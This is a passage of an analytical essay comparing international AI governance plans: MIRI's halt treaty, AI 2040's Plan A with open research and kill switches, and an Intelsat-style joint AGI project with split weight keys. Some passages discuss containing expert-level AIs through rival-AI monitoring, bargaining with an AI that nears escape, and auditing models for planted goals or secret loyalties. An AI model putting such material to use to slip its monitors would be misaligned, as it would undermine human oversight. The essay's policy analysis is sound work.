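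Experts disagree today about how hard alignment is, and the draft provides no panel or vote to determine when they have reached consensus. In practice, the United States and China would decide, with advice from a technical body whose director they appoint and can dismiss. Either country could prolong the halt because it expected to lose the race that followed, and the two together could end it even if every other member objected.

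Negotiators could write a more exact test, such as requiring auditors to find planted goals in 95% of blind trials. Sheshadri and colleagues' AI auditor fell far short of that rate, so such a test would show how much auditing still has to improve. But it would measure how well auditors find goals that other people have planted, in models far weaker than superintelligence. Finke's conflict between clear conditions and conditions that track the real risk applies here.

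Leaving the criteria to people who will know more is reasonable, because any rule written now would rest on today's poor understanding. But other countries would be signing up to an indefinite halt that two governments could end at will, with no say in what the system built afterwards was for. The drafters describe the last stage of their plan, the "safe implementation of superintelligence", in one sentence that doesn't mention whose goals the superintelligence would have.

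The halt could also end because leaders suspect a secret project, before there is evidence of one. The drafters expect that leaders may one day have to decide, based on such a suspicion, whether to keep the agreement or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves.

### A halt or a controlled advance

Many people who share these fears prefer a controlled advance, in which governments slow development and let developers build stronger systems in careful steps. AI 2040's Plan A is one proposal of this kind. Its supporters argue that alignment researchers need capable models, both to experiment on and to use as assistants, so a halt would slow the research that is supposed to allow the halt to end. They also doubt that governments would keep to a halt for decades. If a country pulled out in year 15, more states might by then be able to build superintelligence, and a new deal would be harder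 to reach.

The drafters reply that early AI systems that do research may not be good enough to solve alignment, while better ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires these systems to be aligned already or to do useful work under human control. The drafters think both are unlikely and that betting on either would be irresponsible. They add that developers can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so developers who plan to stop just before it does could easily stop too late. They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and leaders could end the treaty's halt early.

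This reply is strongest if no AI can be both capable enough to do the hard parts of alignment research and weak enough to control. Nobody has shown this, and the draft's premise that nobody understands these systems well makes it hard to be confident of it.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a controlled advance could be dangerous if a deal paused software while hardware kept accumulating. If people later lost control, AI might then improve ten times faster. MIRI's draft reduces this danger by restricting research on better chips and letting the Council cap production, but some danger remains because existing chips stay in use. Destroying those chips and the factories would give other states perhaps a decade's warning of a breakout, but the drafters decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth the shorter warning.

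Supporters of a controlled advance also tend to think it would be easier to negotiate, since countries would give up less. MIRI's *Summary* also describes a gradual route to the halt. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and later negotiate limits. A government could take the first steps without deciding whether it preferred a halt or a controlled advance.

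The draft could turn into a controlled advance, because the technical body may approve runs above 10^24 operations for work it considers safe, provided neither power objects. The main difference is that when the evidence is unclear, the draft lets nobody build the next system, while a controlled advance would let developers go ahead if they showed that they could contain it, even without knowing whether it was aligned.

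## AI 2040's Plan A: a slowdown with open research

The fullest account of a controlled advance is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China avoid both outcomes by slowing AI development together, delaying superintelligence until 2040, and publishing nearly all AI research. The group calls this policy Plan A.

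Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, according to Kokotajlo's interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he thinks every alternative is worse.

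### The timetable

In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, when AI is close to automating AI research. As the blogger hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing capacity and stop all new training runs for about six months. Training resumes in January 2030, once both governments are confident they can prevent the theft of model weights.

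In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train stronger models in monitored data centers. The two governments set a ceiling on the models' abilities and raise it together. In 2035 they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts in every field. For five years, enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment and on most of the world's other problems, and superintelligence follows in 2040. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

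The group chose this stopping point because it thinks people could still contain AI at that level without being sure of its goals. The AIs would work in guarded data centers, where AIs from rival companies would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. If an AI made progress toward escaping, the people overseeing it would be ready to bargain with it. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligent system. MIRI's drafters doubt that they would contain even an AI good enough to solve alignment, which is the main technical disagreement between the two plans.

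Alexander gives several reasons to limit the length of a halt. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, began to collapse within about three years. A longer halt would also give a secret project more time to catch up. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors can't watch every university.

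### Finding the chips

The two governments would send inspectors to the few companies that design and make AI chips, to make sure every new chip goes to an approved site. They would also find the chips already in use and move them to data centers that both sides can audit.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Kokotajlo says in the interview that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that countries could declare.

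The 98.5% is the share of chips that two cooperating governments could trace if companies disclosed their records. Nobody has traced that many yet. Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million frontier chips and expected about a million, or 5%, to remain unaccounted for after further work. On the same count, 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. Governments can demand records that outside researchers never see, so 1.5% is possible, but it depends on China and the United States both handing over accurate sales records.

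Even 300,000 chips could complete a 10^25-operation training run in about a day. Plan A tolerates this because the legal projects would have far more compute. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that cutting research compute tenfold slows an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about sixfold. If that relation held, a hundredfold cut would slow it 36-fold. Published research would make up some of the difference, but the group calculates that a secret project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

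Ordinary computers matter less because a government could hardly enlist enough of them in secret to train a frontier model. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest training run so far on chips spread across many locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

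Alexander thinks the equipment for monitoring declared data centers could be ready in one or two years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. Alexander's timeline is optimistic compared with Ansari's estimate of five and a half to eight years for controls built into chips. The plan's initial stop to training helps, because inspectors can use much cruder tools to confirm that nobody is training anything than to check an approved training run.

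### Destroying computers if the deal fails

Forethought's warning about chips piling up during a pause is aimed at this scenario, in which total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal failed in 2039, companies could devote all of that compute to building superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the deal breaks down. The data centers that each side built after signing would be destroyed, leaving both roughly where they started. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches that the rival would control. The scenario also puts Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them.

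In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Their governments would bargain over sovereignty and technology, as would those of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Friedman also doubts that making data centers vulnerable would stabilize the deal. In a crisis, each side might want to strike first, or to disable the other's kill switches before breaking out of the deal.

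By the late 2030s the threat would also be much harder to carry out. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs in the scenario, and the AIs in those data centers do most of the work, so blowing up the data centers would shut down the economy. Larsen takes Forethought's criticism seriously and suggests that someone write a version of Plan A that limits compute more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce.

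### Total research transparency

Under Plan A, companies would publish their AI algorithms, code and experiments as they went along, a policy called "total research transparency." This would let everyone see almost everything, whereas most plans for inspecting AI development try to show rivals as little as possible.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes how this would work. Companies would serve customers from data centers that could run only approved models, and most customers' conversations would stay private. The companies would train models and run experiments in separate data centers, on campuses where American and Chinese monitors would make sure that each company logged what it did.

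The logs would go into two databases. One, which no human could read, would hold the weights, the models' internal activity, some of the training data and some training settings. The other would hold everything else, including the code and the reasoning that models write out. Anyone could ask for information from the second database, and whatever left the campus would become public. Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus and experiment on unfinished models, as the companies' own researchers do.

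To protect the weights, the campus would send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and people would bid to use that bandwidth. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 12 days. Alexander writes that stealing a model would take decades, but this would be true only if models were hundreds of times larger or thieves could use only a small fraction of the bandwidth. The public record of all outgoing data might expose a theft, but anyone who knew how to decode the record could also get a copy of the stolen model.

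The supplement compares this design with more secretive ones.

| Option | Who sees the research | Estimated share of new algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, who may go home; the public gets edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | 14% |
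| Ban on large-scale research | Nobody, since there are no new algorithms | None |

The first figure is below 100% because some advances consist of huge datasets, which would stay inside. The group calls all these numbers very rough and would like security experts to improve them. It still chose open research because, by these estimates, editing the reports would do fairly little to keep algorithms secret, since researchers can carry most ideas home in their heads. Only locking the researchers in would keep most algorithms secret, and then governments would have to trust whatever the auditors inside told them.

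### The case for publishing

The group favors openness mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. The two governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which training methods to ban. If the evidence stayed secret, they would have to rely on experts at the companies they were regulating. Publishing the evidence would let academics and competitors find mistakes in a company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe to build or use.

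Open research would also weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but each company has a reason to develop models that don't, in case a competitor does so first. Everyone would see a competitor start such work, and the company that finished it would have to share the result. Under government audits alone, the company might continue the work and try to persuade the auditors that its new design was harmless.

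Cotra, who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, agrees that full openness would make alignment much easier to govern. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess which facts would turn out to matter. Once people agreed that some practice was dangerous, checking for it would be almost trivial, because anyone could look. Rules could also be vaguer, because if a company obeyed the letter of a rule but violated its purpose, researchers at competing companies would notice, and they have the expertise and motive to complain.

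Openness also changes the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector can't steal an algorithm that its owner has already published. Under Plan A, the secrets that remain are mostly the weights. But the leader has to give up the lead that its secrets protected, and it does so at the start.

The group's boldest claim is that recording every step of training would prevent a company or government from giving a model a secret loyalty unless Washington and Beijing colluded. This goes too far, because some of the training data would be in the database that nobody can read, and checking the training data was the method that worked best for Lamerton and Roger. AI screeners inside the campus could search the closed data, as Plan A would require, but everyone would then be relying on the screeners.

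Open records also can't show what a model learned from honest data. Thousands more people could test the model's goals, with far better access than auditors have today. This would surely help, but they would still be using the same imperfect tests.

### Does openness spread dangerous methods?

The most serious worry about publishing everything is that someone may discover how to build superintelligence with few chips. After the AI Futures Project released its scenario, one critic predicted that open research would probably produce such a method and make it available worldwide. The critic would let American and Chinese officials into each other's laboratories but make it a serious crime to spread what they saw, as the United States does with nuclear weapon designs.

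Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would hurt the public's ability to judge risks and safety cases. He was open to them if governments were willing and someone could reduce the harm. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, asked what would keep the deal stable afterwards. If the two governments were the only ones who knew of a method that needed few chips, each could run it without the other knowing. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery of such a method.

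Plan A also tries to make such discoveries rarer. Regulators would steer companies toward progress from larger training runs, which benefits only those with enough chips, and away from new ideas that anyone could read and use. Among algorithmic improvements, they would prefer those that are hard to copy, such as methods that work only at great scale. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden advances requiring far less than frontier compute have been rare.

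They have been rare so far, but one would be enough, and the plan lasts more than a decade and puts vast numbers of expert-level AIs to work. Publication can't be undone, so a government that began with openness and regretted it could keep only later discoveries secret. Some readers also worry that people could use newly published techniques to improve models whose weights are already public, and no treaty can recall those weights.

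*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* recounts one such case from the scenario. A company gets close to continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The news spreads immediately. The method would be worth a lot of money, but it would also help any secret project, and it would undermine safety cases that rely on studying a model before release, since the model would keep changing afterwards. Experts around the world debate it in public.

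The group prefers that each country regulate its own companies while the others watch, with no central regulator. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* presents this as an advantage of openness. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects the charge that a small elite would decide which research to permit. American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban extremely dangerous work, but anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban.

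People who can inspect the evidence don't necessarily get a vote. Borderline cases would be common. One reader imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its model smoother to use, with the approval of a lenient Indian regulator. Foreign academics suspect that the method has made the model smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. Such a case would be much harder to argue about than an extra thousand chips.

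### Who would still make discoveries?

A company has less reason to pay for research if its competitors immediately get every discovery. The AI Futures Project considers this a benefit because it wants algorithms to improve slowly. Companies would compete on price and service instead, and the group expects AI to become an ordinary industry with suppliers in many countries, like cars or telecoms.

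One objection is that ending secrecy wouldn't slow research enough. The first company to use a discovery would still gain something before the others caught up. Researchers have also openly published many of the field's most important ideas, including the transformer, so openness might not remove much of what drives progress.

Companies could also have less incentive to do some safety work. The supplement warns of "safety theater," in which a company might avoid the tests most likely to reveal misbehavior in its models because it would have to publish the embarrassing results. Under Plan A, outsiders could run those tests, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since companies know best where to look for misbehavior.

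Leading companies would resist all of this, and according to the supplement, much of the American executive branch probably would too. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because Washington would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up hugely valuable secrets and then surrender much of its own lead over China. Cotra thinks the world will most likely have to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors.

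Even people who like the plan are unsure what order its steps should come in. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

### Conflicting values

Plan A does not set a common alignment target. Alexander expects each country with AI to either instill its own values in its systems or let companies and individuals choose. Aligned AIs would then settle conflicts by bargaining, in ways people might not be able to follow. Open research would at least let other countries see which values a developer had tried to instill.

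Around 2040, once people were very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Presidents would still make ordinary policy, but if a general seized power and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The AIs might build superintelligence soon afterwards or wait for decades.

Countries that don't build AI would join as observers without a real vote. In exchange for following the rules, they would get data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The amount of wealth to share would depend on growth. In the scenario, a yearly "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

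Access to the models gives a country less influence than a say in their values would. Published algorithms would let a country train an AI with its own values, but only if it could afford the chips. Brazil might be able to, but Malawi probably couldn't and would have to hope that someone else's AI bargained on its behalf.

The scenario's epilogue and its supplement on space also discuss how to divide the resources of other galaxies. Roughly, everyone alive would get a claim to an equal share, which they could sell for property on Earth. Rules would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. The group also considers making people wait before they can sell, releasing the resources in portions over many centuries, and reserving a tenth for people who had behaved altruistically.

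Critics say that letting people sell these claims would make today's inequality permanent. Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the wealth. The epilogue says something similar could happen with galaxies, but that this would be tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards. One critic replies that resources would then buy years of life as well as luxuries, so the poor would die much sooner. This critic would forbid sales or leave most of space for later generations to allocate.

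It isn't certain that most people would sell. Another reader points out that there may not be enough wealth on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. But the criticism matters even if nobody ever reaches another galaxy, because a government that expects the division of wealth in 2040 to last forever has a strong reason to take as much as it can before then, and to oppose any safety measure that slows it down.

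Readers also worried that people would ask their AIs to keep them faithful to a religion or ideology forever. In the comments on *AI 2040*, one of its authors responded to questions like these by saying that AIs may become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of them, and that people should mostly leave the work to the AIs. But the author added that making them that good may be very difficult and won't happen by default.

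### How long could the pause last?

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, and Gan wrote the November 2026 model of secret breakouts partly as a test for it. The model has a leader with capability *F* and a follower with capability *B*, on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress per month is:

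*dB/dt* = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ · max(*F* − *B*, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is *a*, and e^(γ*t*) is the growth in research capacity over time. The ratio φ(*B*)/φ(0) is the speedup that researchers get from their own models, which makes research ten times faster at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and Gan sets δ at 10.6%.

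At the start, the follower is six months behind and the gap is 0.058. Diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research only 0.0014, so 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

During a joint pause, the gap stays the same while both countries accumulate chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles only every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began, so its catch-up time falls by more than half.

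Gan then asks when both countries would choose to cooperate. Let *C* be what a country gets from cooperation, *R* what it gets from a race and *T* what it gets from a breakout that nobody answers in time. Monitoring has an intensity *m*, the average number of discoveries per month while someone is cheating, and each unit costs η. If a country has *w* months to respond, cooperation can hold as long as:

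ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most that either country would pay for. In the example, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1 and *T* is 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in a race and gets 1, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. That is low for an agreement about superintelligence. To stop most breakouts, a government would have to pay for much more monitoring.

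With η at 27, the cost of deterrence rises like this:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The countries' loss from deterring cheating equals their gain when the catch-up time is 6.89 months, at month 18.9. After that, they could still deter cheating but would no longer be willing to accept the loss.

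An agreement that also commits the follower to the leader's safety research, and checks that it does the work, lasts until month 25.5. Cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so each country will pay more to protect it. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is month 31.8, but only because Gan's example pause lasts 36 months. A breakout after month 31.8 would come too late to succeed before the scheduled restart. That limit would not apply in a five-year pause, but support would still end at about month 36 under the same equations.

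All of these dates come well before month 60, when the baseline follower would need about a month to catch up. Compute may grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than Gan assumes, since Forethought's figures imply that it doubles only about every 13 months between 2033 and 2040. Using that rate in Gan's equation moves the end of support to between three and four years.

The assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan says that no evidence guides the assumptions about how much countries value survival and control. Different inputs change the result a lot. In a version that uses the scenario's risks, a full race from the start has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable until research during the pause has made racing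 safer. In this version, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Plan A also differs from Gan's example in ways that could help it. The cheating party in the example secretly resumes its whole research program, whereas under Plan A most chips would be in audited buildings, and a hidden project would have only a small share of the growing stock. Kill switches, if they worked, could also disable the chips that make late cheating so quick.

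Plan A's openness, however, is meant to help other companies and countries reach the frontier, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to keep because a party that cheats takes the lead immediately. At the baseline cost, equals can't sustain an agreement if a six-month lead is decisive. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, they can sustain an agreement until month 12.4. Gan's pause also begins when AI can automate AI engineering, whereas Plan A's begins at the top of the scale, where secret research would presumably go faster.

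A treaty with a fixed deadline for catching cheats would get weaker every month, whatever the right numbers are. In Gan's example, inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout are fast enough on the first day. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so the same inspectors would discover the breakout after it had succeeded.

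## Intelsat for AGI: a joint developer with weighted votes

Plan A leaves each country free to give its AI systems its own values. Countries that built one system together would have to agree on its goals and on a way to settle disagreements. The most detailed plan for a joint project borrows its voting rules from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

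### The satellite consortium of 1964

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. It had a large technical lead over its allies, and AT&T, which carried nearly all international calls from the country, was already planning a system. But AT&T's satellites would mostly have served rich countries, and the government wanted to win over poorer ones before the Soviet Union did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes how the United States brought in its allies while keeping control.

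In August 1962, Congress authorized the creation of a private company called COMSAT. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the network and bought satellites through competitive contracts. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to the project's inventions and technical data.

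Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. These figures don't quite fit together, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. The initial share was probably closer to 61%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch by two months, but they couldn't stop it if those three sided with the Americans.

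The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to insist on one vote per country. It also had to promise its allies a later renegotiation. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40% however much the country used the network, and COMSAT lost its role as manager. By then Intelsat had achieved its main aim. Its first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent in time for the 1969 moon landing.

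The United States accepted a smaller role later because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. Forethought concedes that this trade would be less attractive to a country whose lead in AI was growing. Satellites also did not enable their operator to ignore a treaty, and armed forces launched separate systems for secret communications. Governments would find it much harder to separate the civilian and military uses of a superintelligent system.

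In one respect, America's allies are in a stronger position now. In 1964 they had no satellite technology the Americans needed, whereas today's chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories.

### What MacAskill's draft would set up

MacAskill (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the same plan with its complete treaty text. MacAskill calls the plan a best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong.

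The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join by buying shares and accepting the rules.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would own the resulting models and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that because a project far ahead of its competitors could slow down or stop at the most dangerous points without being overtaken. MIRI's drafters want to stop before those points, and would presumably regard the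 extra speed as reckless.

Members would need the project's permission to train a model outside it using more than 10^27 operations, and they would have to let inspectors confirm that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The 10^27 limit is a thousand times MIRI's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at about 40% of its peak speed would take about 290 days to reach it, so most companies would be unaffected.

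Countries that don't join would still be "in good standing" if they stayed under the limit and didn't attack members. They would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in products made with AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the reasoning for this design. Because other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions and the United States would run the project day to day, the project should be able to act faster, and US policymakers should be more likely to accept it.

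MacAskill proposes that the other democracies form a bloc first and then bargain with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and they could threaten to withhold lithography machines or sell them to China. A government that expected a rival to have superintelligence within two years might well make such threats, though they sound far-fetched today. MacAskill adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

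### Votes on the AI's goals

Under the draft treaty, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and all others need a simple majority. Major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and which constraints to put on the model spec. Forethought's example of such a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

Votes follow shares in the project.

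| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

With 52% of the votes, the United States can decide every ordinary question alone, and no coalition can reach a majority without it. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders hold 15% between them, so the nine founders together can just pass a major decision with 67%. Countries outside the founding group could never hold more than 33%, a third of a point too little to block even a major decision.

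All of this assumes that the total includes every share. Companies and individuals can buy shares but can't vote, and the draft doesn't specify whether their shares count toward the total. If they don't, the American percentage of the votes rises whenever a company buys shares.

| Shares left out of the total | American share of the votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.0% |
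| 10 points bought by companies | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| 22 points bought by companies | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| All 23 points, because nobody has bought them yet | 67.5% | 87.0% |

Once companies hold 22 points, the United States has 52 of the 78 voting points, exactly two-thirds, and can change the AI's goals without anyone else's agreement. The last row may matter more, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages to pay for one training run after another. If unsold points don't count either, the United States would start with a two-thirds majority and keep it until other countries had bought at least a point.

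The plan's summary includes a safeguard against this, requiring major decisions to have the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. Six of the nine founders would then have to agree, so any four could block a change, including the four chip-making founders. But the treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight in a rough draft, but negotiators would have to fix it because the allies' say over the AI's goals may depend on the safeguard.

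The two versions also differ on the model spec. The summary makes "fundamental aspects" of the spec a major decision, which suggests that anything fundamental would need two-thirds support. In the treaty text, only constraints on the spec are major decisions. Under that wording, the United States could write the rest by simple majority, and the AI would lack any constraint the members failed to agree on. A country that wanted the AI to favor it would only have to vote against the constraint forbidding this.

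The allies could respond by refusing to deploy the model, since deployment is a major decision too. But the draft doesn't define deployment. A developer could use a model inside the project for months, to do research or train its successor, before offering it to anyone else.

The loyalty clause is also narrow. An AI that served the nine founders and ignored Indonesia would comply, because it would not be loyal to any single country. No article requires the model spec to give weight to the interests of people in other countries. The treaty's opening section does describe beneficial AI as protecting individual rights and helping people live longer and happier lives, and the project's stated aim is to benefit all humanity, but these are statements of purpose.

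MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) note in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that any constitution will be unclear in some situations, so somebody has to interpret or change it. They expect the project's board to have the final word by default, which would give it ultimate control over the AI. Because the United States holds a majority on that board, an AI that referred its doubts to the board and obeyed an ordinary majority would in practice take instructions from Washington, even if its model spec forbade loyalty to any country. To prevent this, the spec could require the AI to treat questions about its own goals as major decisions.

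The other founders would also need evidence that the finished model complied with the clause. Members of the original Intelsat could see its technical data, but the new draft gives founders no right to examine the training data, which is where Lamerton and Roger were most successful at finding secret loyalties. Hadshar and MacAskill had earlier suggested full technical access for founders and limited access for other members. If the new treaty included that, eight governments could audit the model themselves, and everyone else would have to rely on what those governments reported.

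### Splitting the key

Votes can't restrain the United States if it breaks the treaty, because enforcement is also a major decision and can't pass without American votes. MacAskill therefore adds two physical controls to keep the United States from taking over the data centers once AGI exists. One is to encrypt the model weights and divide the means of decrypting them among the founders, so that no one can use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agree.

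MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and choose its slope at random, say 3. The line passes through 10, 13 and 16 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and each country gets one of these points.

| Country | Position | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|
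| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

Two points determine a line, so A and C can find the secret by combining theirs. The line rises by 6 over two positions, so its slope is 3 and its starting value, the secret, is 7. Country A can't do this alone, because lines with every possible starting value pass through its point. To ensure that one point reveals nothing about the secret, the method uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. Each possible secret then matches exactly one slope, and A has no reason to think any secret more likely than the others.

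For a larger group, the countries use a curve. Nine founders who wanted any six to be able to recover the secret would use a polynomial with six coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every value of *s* equally possible. Each point is as large as the secret, so in practice the founders would encrypt the model weights with a short, ordinary key and split only that key.

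This gives the allies much more power than the votes do. The United States would hold one of the nine shares, so any four of the others could keep the weights locked. Six allies could also unlock them without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted files and chips to run them on. An American government that had insisted on a majority of the votes might balk at this.

A split key protects weights only in storage. Today's chips have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and the developer needs them in usable form throughout training. The country that controls the building could copy the weights at either stage, or keep the model running after the other founders withdrew their consent. The key also doesn't restrict what people ask the model to do. Chips that kept the decrypted weights sealed inside and regularly required fresh approval would help, but they would rely on the kind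 of security features that, as Baker and colleagues noted, researchers have repeatedly broken.

### Shared kill switches

The other control is meant for a model that is already running. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers, so an allied prime minister could shut them down even if American troops seized them.

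The draft doesn't specify whether one leader acting alone could use a switch to stop the whole project. If so, any of the nine governments could stop it, and an attacker would need to compromise only one of them. If each switch had an independent 2% chance a year of being misused or hacked, the chance of this happening to at least one of the nine would be about 17% a year. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce that risk, but would also make the switches slower and easier to obstruct.

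MacAskill admits that the United States would plausibly never accept the switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version, in which each founder holds a portion of the chips and can destroy that portion. If the United States broke the treaty, it could then lose its allies' chips but would keep its own. This would deter a takeover only if Washington valued the lost chips more than sole control of the AI and hadn't already copied the weights to data centers its allies couldn't reach.

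### Who gets a say

The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people. If every country were in good standing, Kenya would get about 0.06% of the equity from the reserved shares and India about 0.9%. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so both would have to invest to get one. The treaty text mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, so a country that didn't join might get income from its shares but no votes. That income isn't secure either, because the founders can amend the treaty and decide which countries are in good standing.

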